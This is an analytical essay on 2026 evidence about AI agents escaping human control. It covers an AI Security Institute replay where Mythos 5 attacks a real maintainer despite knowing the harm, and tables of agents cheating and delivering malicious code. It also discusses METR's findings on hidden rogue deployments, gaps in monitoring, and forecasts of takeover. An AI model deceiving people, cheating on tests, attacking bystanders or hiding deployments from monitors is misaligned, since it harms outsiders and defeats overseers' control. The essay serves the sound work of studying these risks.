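The White House wants to stay ahead of China, and Trump also expects AI to make the country rich. The Jerusalem Post's *'China, Democrats hoax'* reports that he told Huang in their call that data centres "make people wealthy" and called them "the oil of the next 20 to 25 years". *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that when the stock market fell sharply in November, Trump intervened to get Huang reinstated as Nvidia's chief executive. An administration that cares this much about Nvidia has a reason to play down warnings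 that would reduce demand for the company's chips. But it also restricted two of Anthropic's models in June, so its interest in growth does not explain everything it does.

### What a motive can show

If motive alone were enough to dismiss a claim, we would have to dismiss the claims of nearly everyone in this dispute. You can test a locksmith's claim that your front door is easy to open by trying the door, even if the locksmith wants to sell you a lock.

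Readers don't have to trust Amodei to believe several of the most important claims about 2026. Hugging Face has its own records of the attack, and AISI saw agents deceive real people during its own tests. Amodei's motives matter more when he says that AI has been advancing drastically faster since the summer because AI is helping to build its successors. The AI companies hold the best evidence for that, and outsiders see only what the companies choose to share.

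Motive also matters when a claim is vague. Amodei's warning about a botnet within 6 to 12 months depends on his judgement of how quickly models will improve. A chief executive whose company benefits from appearing both powerful and responsible can slant that judgement without lying, and may not notice doing it. It makes sense to give the forecast less weight until someone independent has examined the reasons for it, but not to treat it as false, since a company can profit from a true warning.

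### Warnings from people with nothing to sell

AISI is a government body and sells no models. Its report on the July tests was also embarrassing, because the institute had switched off the safeguards and had not told the agents to leave real people alone. Its account of what the agents did is therefore particularly credible, though it has not endorsed Amodei's timetable.

METR is a more complicated case because it depends on AI companies for access. Sacks has questioned its independence, and Karpf quotes the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR is understaffed and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. An evaluator may also seem more important when people are frightened. But METR's dependence on access should mostly make it gentler with the companies. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack admitted they worried that too harsh a report would discourage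 future invitations. If that worry affected their report, it probably made OpenAI look better than it should.

Häggström and Krueger don't sell AI either, and they want far stricter measures than Amodei does. They are not neutral, since Krueger runs a campaign group and both have public positions to defend. Still, if the companies had invented the danger to protect themselves, it would be odd for some of the most alarmed people to want to stop the companies altogether.

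Among these outsiders, AISI and METR give good evidence that agents can escape limits and mislead people. Häggström and Krueger add arguments about where this could lead, but they have no special access to unreleased models. Checking the companies' claims about those models requires someone inside who does not answer to the companies.

### Writing rules that do not depend on good intentions

The embedded evaluators Amodei proposes are meant to be such people, and he compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Without that, he expects the evaluators to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed as an independent check on the energy company Enron. In November Amodei asked Congress to make embedded evaluators compulsory, which answers part of this objection.

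It does not answer Karpf's point about money. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator who works in the same office and has the same skills, but earns a fifth as much, will eventually apply for one of those jobs. If evaluators instead earn similar salaries from people who have invested in Anthropic, they are not very independent either.

Legislators can reduce this problem without deciding whether Amodei is sincere. They could assign evaluators to companies, as Anthropic itself proposed in June, pay them from a common levy, and make them wait before taking a job at a company they have inspected. They could also keep the exemptions for small developers, leave liability in place, and refuse any antitrust exemption broader than a specific safety measure requires. Each of these measures would make the rules less useful to incumbents without weakening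 protection against dangerous models.

They could also have the government do the testing itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that this could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors, since there are only about five frontier developers. This resembles the DMV that Sacks warned about, but with so few companies to test, delays should be fairly short.

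## Whether cheating on tests could grow into a lasting loss of control

Legislators can write rules that do not require trusting AI companies, but how strict those rules should be depends on what the July agents' behaviour could lead to. The agents were trying to beat an automated scorer. Cotra's six-step argument starts from that kind of cheating and ends in an AI takeover. Its early steps require agents to come to want a hidden deployment, to be able to keep one running, and to be able to stop people from finding it and shutting it down. Researchers have gathered a fair amount of evidence on all three conditions since the summer, much of it from simulations.

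### What Mythos 5 did when told that its target was real

In the worst run of AISI's July test, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code past a volunteer software maintainer. It called the people it targeted "personas", which suggests that it took them for characters in the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this fairly innocent explanation at AISI by replaying the run with better information.

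On a long task, a model cannot keep the whole record of its work in view, so the software periodically replaces the record with a summary and the model continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted its code and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test and that the agent was on the real internet. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with a simulator generating website replies so that nothing reached anyone outside. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would harm a real person.

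With about four statements added, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of bounds and would harm someone, but it still attacked when it resumed the task. Even with all 16 statements added, it attacked in every run.

The researchers then added a section that told the model not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Järviniemi and colleagues find those three concerning, but the other 22 are informative too, because they show that a direct order usually stopped a model that 16 facts about a real victim had not. An instruction seems far more likely to stop Mythos 5 than the prospect of harming a stranger.

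Telling models not to cheat doesn't reliably stop them either. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models hacking challenges with increasingly strict warnings against cheating. The strictest warning cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. But warnings made four of the models cheat more, and some of the cheating shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the computers that ran the test.

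Mythos 5 was the worst case in AISI's replay, though six of the seven models often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, all Anthropic's, showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for believing that the maintainer was fake. For instance, it often inferred that an AI agent was running the maintainer's project because the project contained a file called CLAUDE.md, but a person who programs with Claude's help could have the same file. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid reasons, and every one they observed favoured the conclusion that let the attack go ahead.

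Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the task, though they say this is hard to establish. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives a similar explanation, blaming lax security, motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

So the innocent explanation mostly fails. But an agent that finds excuses for hurting a bystander may do so only to finish its work. The replay gives strong evidence of recklessness but little evidence about whether the agent wants to escape.

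### Whether newer models behave better

AISI also built a broader test of 100 simulated hacking challenges. In each one, the model started with a record of its own failed attempts and had a chance to attack someone outside the exercise. The researchers counted how often it went as far as trying to deliver malicious code:

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
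| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |

The 60% does not estimate how often Mythos 5 would attack in ordinary use, or even in an ordinary hacking test. The record of failed attempts may have made attacks more likely in the simulations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of AISI's 43 original July runs.

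Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 attacked much less often, while the rate for OpenAI's models rose with each one tested. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra created fake identities and used them to deceive developers in pre-release tests. A supply-chain attack hides malicious code in software that other people's programs depend on.

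Both trends are hard to interpret because the models often suspected that the scenario was fake. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that the results it was getting back were fabricated. It may therefore have believed that the people it attacked did not exist, but it was still breaking the rules of its task.

Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs that it might be in an alignment test, while Anthropic's newer Claude models did so far more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot tell how much of the fall in misbehaviour comes from better alignment and how much from models recognising the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about this.

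The two models with zeros in the table also held back for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside its task. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, as did Mythos 5 in the runs where it gave up. In one of those runs, Mythos 5 could not get past a captcha to open an account. A model stopped by such obstacles may attack more often once it can get past them.

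### How often agents cheat on ordinary tasks

In December the security company Gray Swan published a comparison covering more developers, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that developers cannot train on them. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

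The table combines Gray Swan's published rates with others from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the tracker.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
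| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Such a wide spread suggests that developers can make models capable without making them cheat often. If OpenAI can get the rate below 1% on tasks like these, other developers can probably cut theirs substantially. This counts against the more fatalistic forecasts, although these models too may behave better when a task looks like a test.

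Low rates can still produce many cases. If a company ran 10,000 agents at a time and 0.8% of them cheated, it would have about 80 cheats to find. In July, one agent that thought its task was impossible asked for help, and its request started a message board for 1,200 agents.

Gray Swan lists this test under "Loss of control", which stretches the term, because deleting a colleague's file is at most a deviation in the scheme of Stix and colleagues. A model that cheats also does not necessarily attempt attacks. Opus 5.5 cheated in about one of every 25 of Gray Swan's runs but never tried to deliver an attack in AISI's.

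### What would show an aim that outlasts the task

In nearly all the misconduct on record, agents were trying to raise a score or complete an assigned task. The July agents are the one partial exception. Wijk and colleagues found that they risked their own runs for the group's experiments. They were no longer pursuing only their own scores, but the group was still trying to beat the same scorer.

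Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, says METR's research on rogue deployments shows that models have a motive to pursue "their own independent goals, like acquiring more compute". But more computing power helps with almost any task, so an agent may seek it only to do better at the task it was given.

Better evidence would come from agents that can't improve their score any further. Suppose an agent has solved its task honestly, has confirmed that its answer is correct, and still holds a password that would let it start other agents. If it is only pursuing the score, it has no use for the password. If it starts other agents anyway, or accepts a lower score to keep its access, that would point to an aim beyond the task. So would copies that kept hiding after every test had ended, or agents on unrelated tasks that kept working towards the same end.

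The events of July could not provide this evidence, because most of the agents on the message board had tasks they could not solve. Researchers could look for it by running a simulation like AISI's with solvable tasks. Finding none would be reassuring only if the models did not realise what the researchers were looking for.

In research from August, Anthropic found that models which had learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour, according to InternetUA. Anthropic calls this work early. It gives some support to the idea that a narrow bad habit can spread, which Cotra's argument depends on, but more serious misbehaviour does not establish a settled wish to stay out of human control.

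### Whether agents could keep a deployment running

The July agents are not known to have copied their own weights to outside machines. If a model's weights stay on the developer's machines, the developer can stop it by shutting those machines down. An agent with a copy of its weights could run elsewhere, though it would also need powerful chips and a way to keep using them. No one has reported finding July agents still running after OpenAI's shutdown, but OpenAI is the only source for most of what happened on its research cluster, so this is weaker evidence than an outside finding would be.

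METR's Frontier Risk Report, the only systematic outside study of this question, covers 16 February to 16 March. The four participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought, and to private information about how the companies used and monitored AI.

METR's conclusion that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments, but not highly robust ones, reflects the agents' uneven abilities. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), an automated summary of METR's findings, puts the agents' time horizon at more than two days, near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. A time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for a task that an agent can complete about half the time. On a test of subversion, the agents scored about 72%, compared with about 90% for human experts.

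Their judgement was much worse. Another automated summary, URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, reports that agents made critical errors, talked themselves into doing easier versions of tasks, and overstated what they had achieved. At least 16% of their successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating. Secure AI Now, a campaign group, is alarmed by METR's findings, but its *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* also notes that the agents lacked the judgement and reliability to survive a serious investigation.

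Reliability matters because a hidden deployment has to get through every day without a mistake that reveals it. If its chance of going unnoticed were 99% each day, and the days were independent, it would have about a one in six chance of lasting six months. At 99.9% a day, the chance would be about 84%. An agent that succeeds at two-day tasks half the time is probably far below both daily rates, but a seemingly small improvement in daily reliability could make a hidden deployment much more likely to last.

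METR acknowledges limits to its study. A company could leave the pilot at any point before it approved the release of its private information, and METR would not disclose that it had left. The companies could also remove private details. METR says it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it could not solidly defend and that was not particularly relevant to its assessment. But the companies had no right to approve the final report, and METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) says the access let METR bound the risk without the caveats its earlier projects needed.

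According to URIBurner, the study also left out indirect ways AI could undermine human control. That is a large omission for anyone worried about Cotra's fifth step, in which rogue agents gain influence through work that people willingly hand them. The assessment is nine months old, and METR expected deployments to become substantially more robust within months. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

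### Whether AI can do AI research without people

Cotra's fifth step requires agents to do most of a company's research, or at least enough that people lose track of it. Agents still seem to lack the judgement to run a research programme by themselves.

According to URIBurner, the critical errors that METR saw came on tasks that are hard to "hill-climb", where an agent cannot simply keep raising a measurable score. Much original research is like this, because nobody can specify a good answer in advance. When Kapoor and colleagues ran their first tests of agents on open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers.

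METR's assessment dates from February and March, and developers have released stronger models since. Both results are also better evidence about whether AI can replace researchers than about the more immediate issue of whether it can speed them up.

A company can lose track of what thousands of agents are doing by giving them more work than its staff can check, whether or not the agents have good research judgement. Agents that overstate their results make that checking harder, even if none of them is trying to take control.

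A group of rogue agents would not need to do original research to interfere with a new model. They could alter its training data if they had enough access, and the agents that took over OpenAI's research cluster in July had extensive access.

### Whether people would notice and stop them

People were slow to notice agents' misbehaviour in 2026, and not only at OpenAI's package store. In a letter to OpenAI, carried by Capitol Releases, a US senator asked how the company had failed to notice its agents posting nearly 20,000 covert messages on public websites over several weeks. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* makes the more general complaint that outside researchers discovered agents' misbehaviour before the companies' own monitoring did.

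Anthropic found four break-ins in its own records, but it found them late. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests and reported three break-ins. In August it found a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which included a fourth break-in from January, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged. The wider search found the same four cases and nothing else as severe.

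A search on that scale is the best evidence that not many break-ins by Anthropic's models remain undiscovered. But Anthropic used one of its own models to judge what the others had done, and the search could find only what the transcripts recorded.

In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, Rein (2026) argues that current agents still seem relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers, since the recent incidents left plenty of evidence in the agents' reasoning and in system logs. Rein wants developers to protect the systems that record and display this evidence as carefully as anything else an attacker might target. An agent that could change what reviewers see could misbehave and still look innocent.

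An agent can also be hard to catch even when it hides nothing. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's monitoring would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in one of its own incidents, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look acceptable. A monitor that reads "this person is simulated" has to check whether the claim is true, and in a hacking test it often would be.

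Asking the agents whether they cheated is not much help. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of AISI's capability evaluations. When testers questioned the models afterwards, most would not admit wrongdoing, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Mythos 5 was more candid in the replay, but its honest answers did not predict what it would do.

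Monitoring has improved since July. Rein cites a case, reported by OpenAI, in which an agent used DNS, the internet's address-lookup system, to reach an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, a person started reviewing it three minutes later, and staff stopped the run about two and a half hours after that. In June, staff had looked into an alert but let the test continue. A response as quick as the later one would have been in time to stop the attack on Hugging Face, but perhaps not a faster attack.

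According to Anthropic, AISI no longer gives agents internet access by default in its hacking tests. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) explains that AISI has also worked on its sandboxes and monitoring. Anthropic has changed its own containment and monitoring and developed security practices for the outside companies that test its models.

AISI reported in December, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), that newer models are harder to oversee than earlier ones. Nobody has shown whether monitoring is improving fast enough to make up for this.

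In an earlier measurement given in METR's report, monitors caught more than 80% of bad behaviour in artificial scenarios, according to URIBurner. At that rate, monitors would have good odds of catching a deployment that has to take hundreds of suspicious actions if their misses were random, but they won't be, because an agent that finds one blind spot can use it again and again.

### The UN panel's reading

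The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI examined the July attack in a brief dated 21 September, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The panel calls the attack one of the clearest real-world warnings yet of one possible route to losing control, in which capable agents pursue goals that conflict with what people intend. It also finds that greater capability can help misaligned systems find loopholes and conceal what they do.

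It does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when one might happen. It also observes that stopping the July agents does not show that people will keep control of more capable ones.

The panel sells no AI models, so its reading lacks the commercial interest that makes people suspicious of Amodei's. But it relied on OpenAI's and Hugging Face's disclosures, METR's investigation and other existing research, so it adds a separate judgement, not new facts. Its caution about dates is notable because it took the warning seriously and still found no basis for putting a number on it. Its point about stopping the agents is a useful reply to people who treat OpenAI's shutdown as proof that all is well, because stopping clumsy agents doesn't show that the same safeguards would stop more skilled ones.

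The brief also warns that an AI failure may spread from one firm or country to another, so anyone who sees only their own share of the incidents will miss some of the patterns. For example, agents from one developer might leave messages on a public website that agents from another later find, and neither company's records would show everything that happened. The companies could not easily have made this observation in their own reports.

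### Which steps have support

The evidence supports the early steps of Cotra's argument much better than the later ones:

| Step | Support | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agents come to want a covert deployment | Partial | They break rules and harm bystanders to finish a task, but nobody has shown an aim that outlasts one |
| They can establish one | Good, for a small one | METR judged it plausible in the spring, and agents took control of a research cluster in July |
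| It escapes detection or survives removal | Partial | Agents went unnoticed for weeks, but they left ample evidence and are not known to have outlasted a shutdown |
| It draws in newer models | Almost none | Agents on one model reused what others had left, apparently by chance |
| The company hands over so much work that the agents in effect run it | Partial | Companies are delegating more, but agents still do poorly at open-ended research and no rogue group has gained from the work |
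| They gain hard power | None | Nothing of the kind has happened |

The first step is the most important gap. Without a lasting aim, or a group of agents that keeps recruiting others to the same scheme, a small rogue deployment is a serious security breach that ends when somebody finds it. Such a breach would begin to renew itself at the fourth step, for which there is almost no evidence.

Amodei's botnet would require much less, since it would not have to recruit new models or run an AI company. Its agents would have to disregard harm to strangers while pursuing a task, which AISI has now observed in several models. They would also have to be much better than they are now at hacking and at keeping control of the machines they seize. The evidence from 2026 therefore makes a bounded loss of control considerably more plausible than a permanent one.

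## How far forecasts of near-term control failure can be trusted

Cotra expects agents to be able to keep a hidden deployment running inside an AI company by the end of February 2027. The typical expert on a large forecasting panel doesn't expect AI to outperform most professionals until about 2050. Both could be right, because an agent can be good at hacking and hiding without outperforming most lawyers or accountants.

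### What each forecast is about

Most of the forecasts people cite in this dispute are about what AI will be able to do, not whether people will control it.

The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI research will be automated. Its main milestone, a superhuman AI researcher, is reached when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicts that this will probably happen in 2027 and gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much, so a law that delayed the milestones would not prove them wrong.

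The 2050 date comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of predicting events). It published the results in June 2026 in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The milestone is a commercial AI system that beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

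The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median date of 2047. Multiplying the experts' 80% by their conditional chances gives an overall chance of very roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. The standard is strict, since an AI that outperformed almost every kind of professional except therapists would not meet it.

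In Anthropic's surveys, 91% of its staff and 39% of US adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026, *The AI expectations gap*). More than half the staff also thought AI could handle at least four-fifths of their current work by then, while only 5% of US workers thought so about their own jobs. The staff may know something the public doesn't, or may be generalising from jobs that suit AI unusually well. Either way, someone who expects AI to make such a discovery can still expect people to be in charge of it.

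The estimates for catastrophe differ the most. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives experts' odds of an AI-related catastrophe as 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, and cites Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades. The gap is wider than it looks, because extinction is much worse than most catastrophes. The experts' figures are also a poor measure of loss of control, because they would include a catastrophe that terrorists caused with an AI that did exactly what they asked.

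| Event | Who made the forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Agents can keep a hidden deployment running inside an AI company | Cotra | "Likely" by the end of February 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Lifland and colleagues | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| AI that can automate all white-collar work | Lifland and colleagues | 35–65% before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown |
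| AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical job | Experts on the institute's panel | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| The same | Superforecasters on the panel | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
| AI can make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | Anthropic staff and US adults | 91% and 39% expect it |
| AI-related catastrophe | Experts on the institute's panel | 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 |
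| AI takeover | Christiano | 10% within one year; near 50% within three if companies take no proactive steps |
| AI kills all humans | Hubinger | Above 10% within a decade |

The economist and columnist Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, mocks turning such a complicated question into a single made-up number. His complaint about precision is fair, but stating numbers exposes disagreements that words would hide. Two people might both call the risk "serious" when one means a 0.3% chance by 2030 and the other means 10% within a year.

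### The 2022 tournament underestimated AI

The best test of general forecasters is the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions about threats to humanity. By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the answers to 38 of the questions were known.

The forecasters greatly underestimated how fast AI would improve. Models did better than forecast on three tests, covering mathematics, general knowledge and reading. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across all four measures, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

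The participants did not underestimate technological progress in general. They overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air by 2024, the median superforecaster by a factor of 32 and the median expert by a factor of 60. They also expected green hydrogen to be cheaper than it was.

Individual forecasters failed to beat a simple program that extended the current trend. The median of their forecasts was considerably more accurate, but still did not clearly beat the program. Extending a trend is therefore a reasonable way to forecast AI capabilities. No such trend exists for control failures, because published incident counts depend heavily on who chooses to report.

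The institute's newer panel may be making the same mistake. In spring 2026 it predicted the length of software task that the best AI could complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This makes the panel's 2050 date less reassuring.

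### "AI 2027" was too fast, but roughly right

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published "AI 2027", a detailed scenario in which AI takes over coding and then AI research, and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. It contained many dated predictions, and Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared them with events:

| Prediction for 2025 | What happened |
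|---|---|
| AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a software-repair test, by mid-2025 | The best score was 74.5% |
| The leading company's annualised revenue reaches $18 billion | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| The leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion in June | OpenAI had reached it by October |
| Agents that order food or book travel appear, but few people use them | Correct |

Overall, they estimated that progress on measurable predictions had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised this to about 75%, and by August to between 70 and 90%. At 75%, a year of predicted progress takes 16 months. That is a good result for a scenario many people would have found outlandish, and much more accurate than the superforecasters' predictions about the mathematics olympiad.

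Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own work, though, and their February figures ranged from 58% to 84% depending on how they combined the results. Their original graph of how quickly AI would master longer coding tasks also contained an error. Progress was 66% of the predicted pace when measured against that graph, but 104% when measured against a corrected version.

The scenario was less accurate about how people and institutions would respond. In it, the Chinese government was merging the country's AI projects and prioritizing computing power by mid-2026, which Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) count as a miss in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The scenario's leading company was also secure against criminal gangs and disloyal insiders. Lifland and colleagues doubt that Anthropic or OpenAI has reached that level, since neither is yet secure against current AI agents.

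This last error matters most for forecasts about control. "AI 2027" predicted somewhat faster progress in capabilities than occurred, but also better security than companies had. An AI could therefore escape earlier than forecast even if capabilities improve more slowly than forecast.

### Why the dates moved in 2026

*A visualization of changing AGI timelines* describes how Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their forecasts later during 2025 and then earlier again in 2026. One milestone they forecast is an automated coder, the point at which the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median forecast for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in April 2026 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*), and by August it was November 2027.

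Colleagues with the same evidence and nearly the same model also disagreed. In August, Halstead's median forecast for the arrival of the automated coder was January 2029, and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland gave a 10% chance that it would arrive by June 2027 and another 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070. Headlines that give only a median leave out most of that uncertainty.

The largest change came in November, mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues translate this into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI, five months ahead of "AI 2027". Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such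 a speed-up by November below 4%. If METR is right, their forecasts for autumn 2026 were much too slow, although their forecasts for 2025 had been a little too fast.

METR's estimate is uncertain, however. METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. At the bottom of that range, AI would account for a speed-up of only about 1.2 times, the figure that Lifland and colleagues use in one version of their model for May. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR could share its main conclusions, but outsiders can't check most of the reasons for them. Even the people who saw the evidence found that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

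Lifland and colleagues ran several other calculations, most of which put the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher between early 2027 and mid-2028. These calculations are not fully independent, because most use the same recent acceleration or Anthropic's own reports of how much AI helps its staff. Cotra works at METR. Agreement among Cotra, METR and the AI Futures Project therefore counts for less than agreement among three groups with separate evidence.

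Forecasters haven't consistently exaggerated the pace of AI progress, so that isn't a reason to dismiss short timelines. Broad panels have mostly predicted slower progress than occurred. The people with the shortest timelines predicted somewhat too fast a pace at first, and have since had to move their dates forward.

### Whether good forecasters of AI can predict a loss of control

In the 2022 tournament, a good record of forecasting benchmarks did not show who was right about catastrophe. The correlations between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their views on long-term risks were all close to zero. The Forecasting Research Institute concludes that short-term accuracy provides limited evidence about whose long-term estimates to believe.

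Kokotajlo's good record on AI progress doesn't show that the AI Futures Project is right about misaligned superintelligence, nor does the superforecasters' good record on elections and wars show that their low estimates of catastrophe are right.

Forecasts of control failure are hard to trust partly because there is no base rate, meaning no record of how often it has happened in comparable cases. A weather forecaster who says there is a 30% chance of rain can check hundreds of similar days, but there aren't hundreds of companies that have each run a million capable agents for a year, so nobody can count how many lost control of them. What happened in July is one case, and people disagree about how to classify it.

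To predict control failure, a forecaster has to judge what agents will be able to do, what they will try to do, how well companies will guard against it and how quickly people will react. Companies' safeguards and people's reactions depend on decisions that managers and legislators have not made yet, and the forecast itself may influence those decisions. If Cotra's warning persuades companies to improve their security, her forecast becomes less likely to come true.

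AI may eventually improve these forecasts. In September the Forecasting Research Institute launched a dashboard of estimates by a group of leading models of the chance of various catastrophes. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialised AI forecasters now match or beat the best people on traditional questions, such as who will win an election. But researchers still need to find out how quickly their accuracy falls on less conventional ones. Questions about events that have never happened are among the least conventional, so the dashboard's estimates should carry little extra authority for now.

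### Illustration: multiplying six steps

Cotra's route to a takeover has six steps, and people often respond to such an argument by multiplying the probabilities of its steps. If each step has a 50% chance of happening, given that the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all six is about 1.6%. If each has an 80% chance, the result is about 26%. These made-up numbers show how two people can seem fairly close on every step but differ nearly seventeenfold on the conclusion.

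Multiplying the probabilities of individual steps can mislead when the steps are correlated. Six steps, each judged separately to have a 50% chance, give a total of about 1.6%. But agents that could hide from a security team for months would probably also be good at recruiting a new model. If the first step had a 50% chance, and each later step had an 80% chance once the earlier ones had happened, the total would be about 16%.

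It can also mislead when there are other routes to a disaster, such as Amodei's botnet. If that route had a 5% chance, Cotra's had a 1.6% chance, and the two were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 6.5%.

The result also depends on how many steps the forecast is divided into. Replacing the last step with three steps, each with a 50% chance, lowers the result from 1.6% to 0.4%, even though the actual risk is the same. A sceptic can lower almost any forecast this way, and an alarmed forecaster can raise one by leaving out a step that could easily fail. The six steps are more useful for finding where two people disagree than for calculating a probability.

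### Illustration: how much July should change anyone's mind

Suppose that in June 2026 someone thought there was a 2% chance that the world was "dangerous", meaning that people will lose control of AI within a few years unless they change course. July's attack should raise that estimate only if such an attack was more likely in a dangerous world than in a safe one, and the size of the increase depends on how many times more likely it was.

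A 2% chance is odds of 1 to 49. If the attack was three times as likely in a dangerous world as in a safe one, the odds become 3 to 49, or about 5.8%. If it was 1.5 times as likely, they become 1.5 to 49, or about 3%.

| Estimate in June | If July was 1.5 times likelier in a dangerous world | If July was 3 times likelier |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | 5.8% |
| 20% | 27% | 43% |

Much of the argument about July is about that ratio. Khlaaf would presumably put it near 1, since a company that neglects basic security will have break-ins whether or not AI is about to escape human control. Cotra would put it higher, because she did not expect so many agents to cooperate on cheating for so long. People who would have given similar odds in June may now agree on nearly every fact and differ mainly on the ratio.

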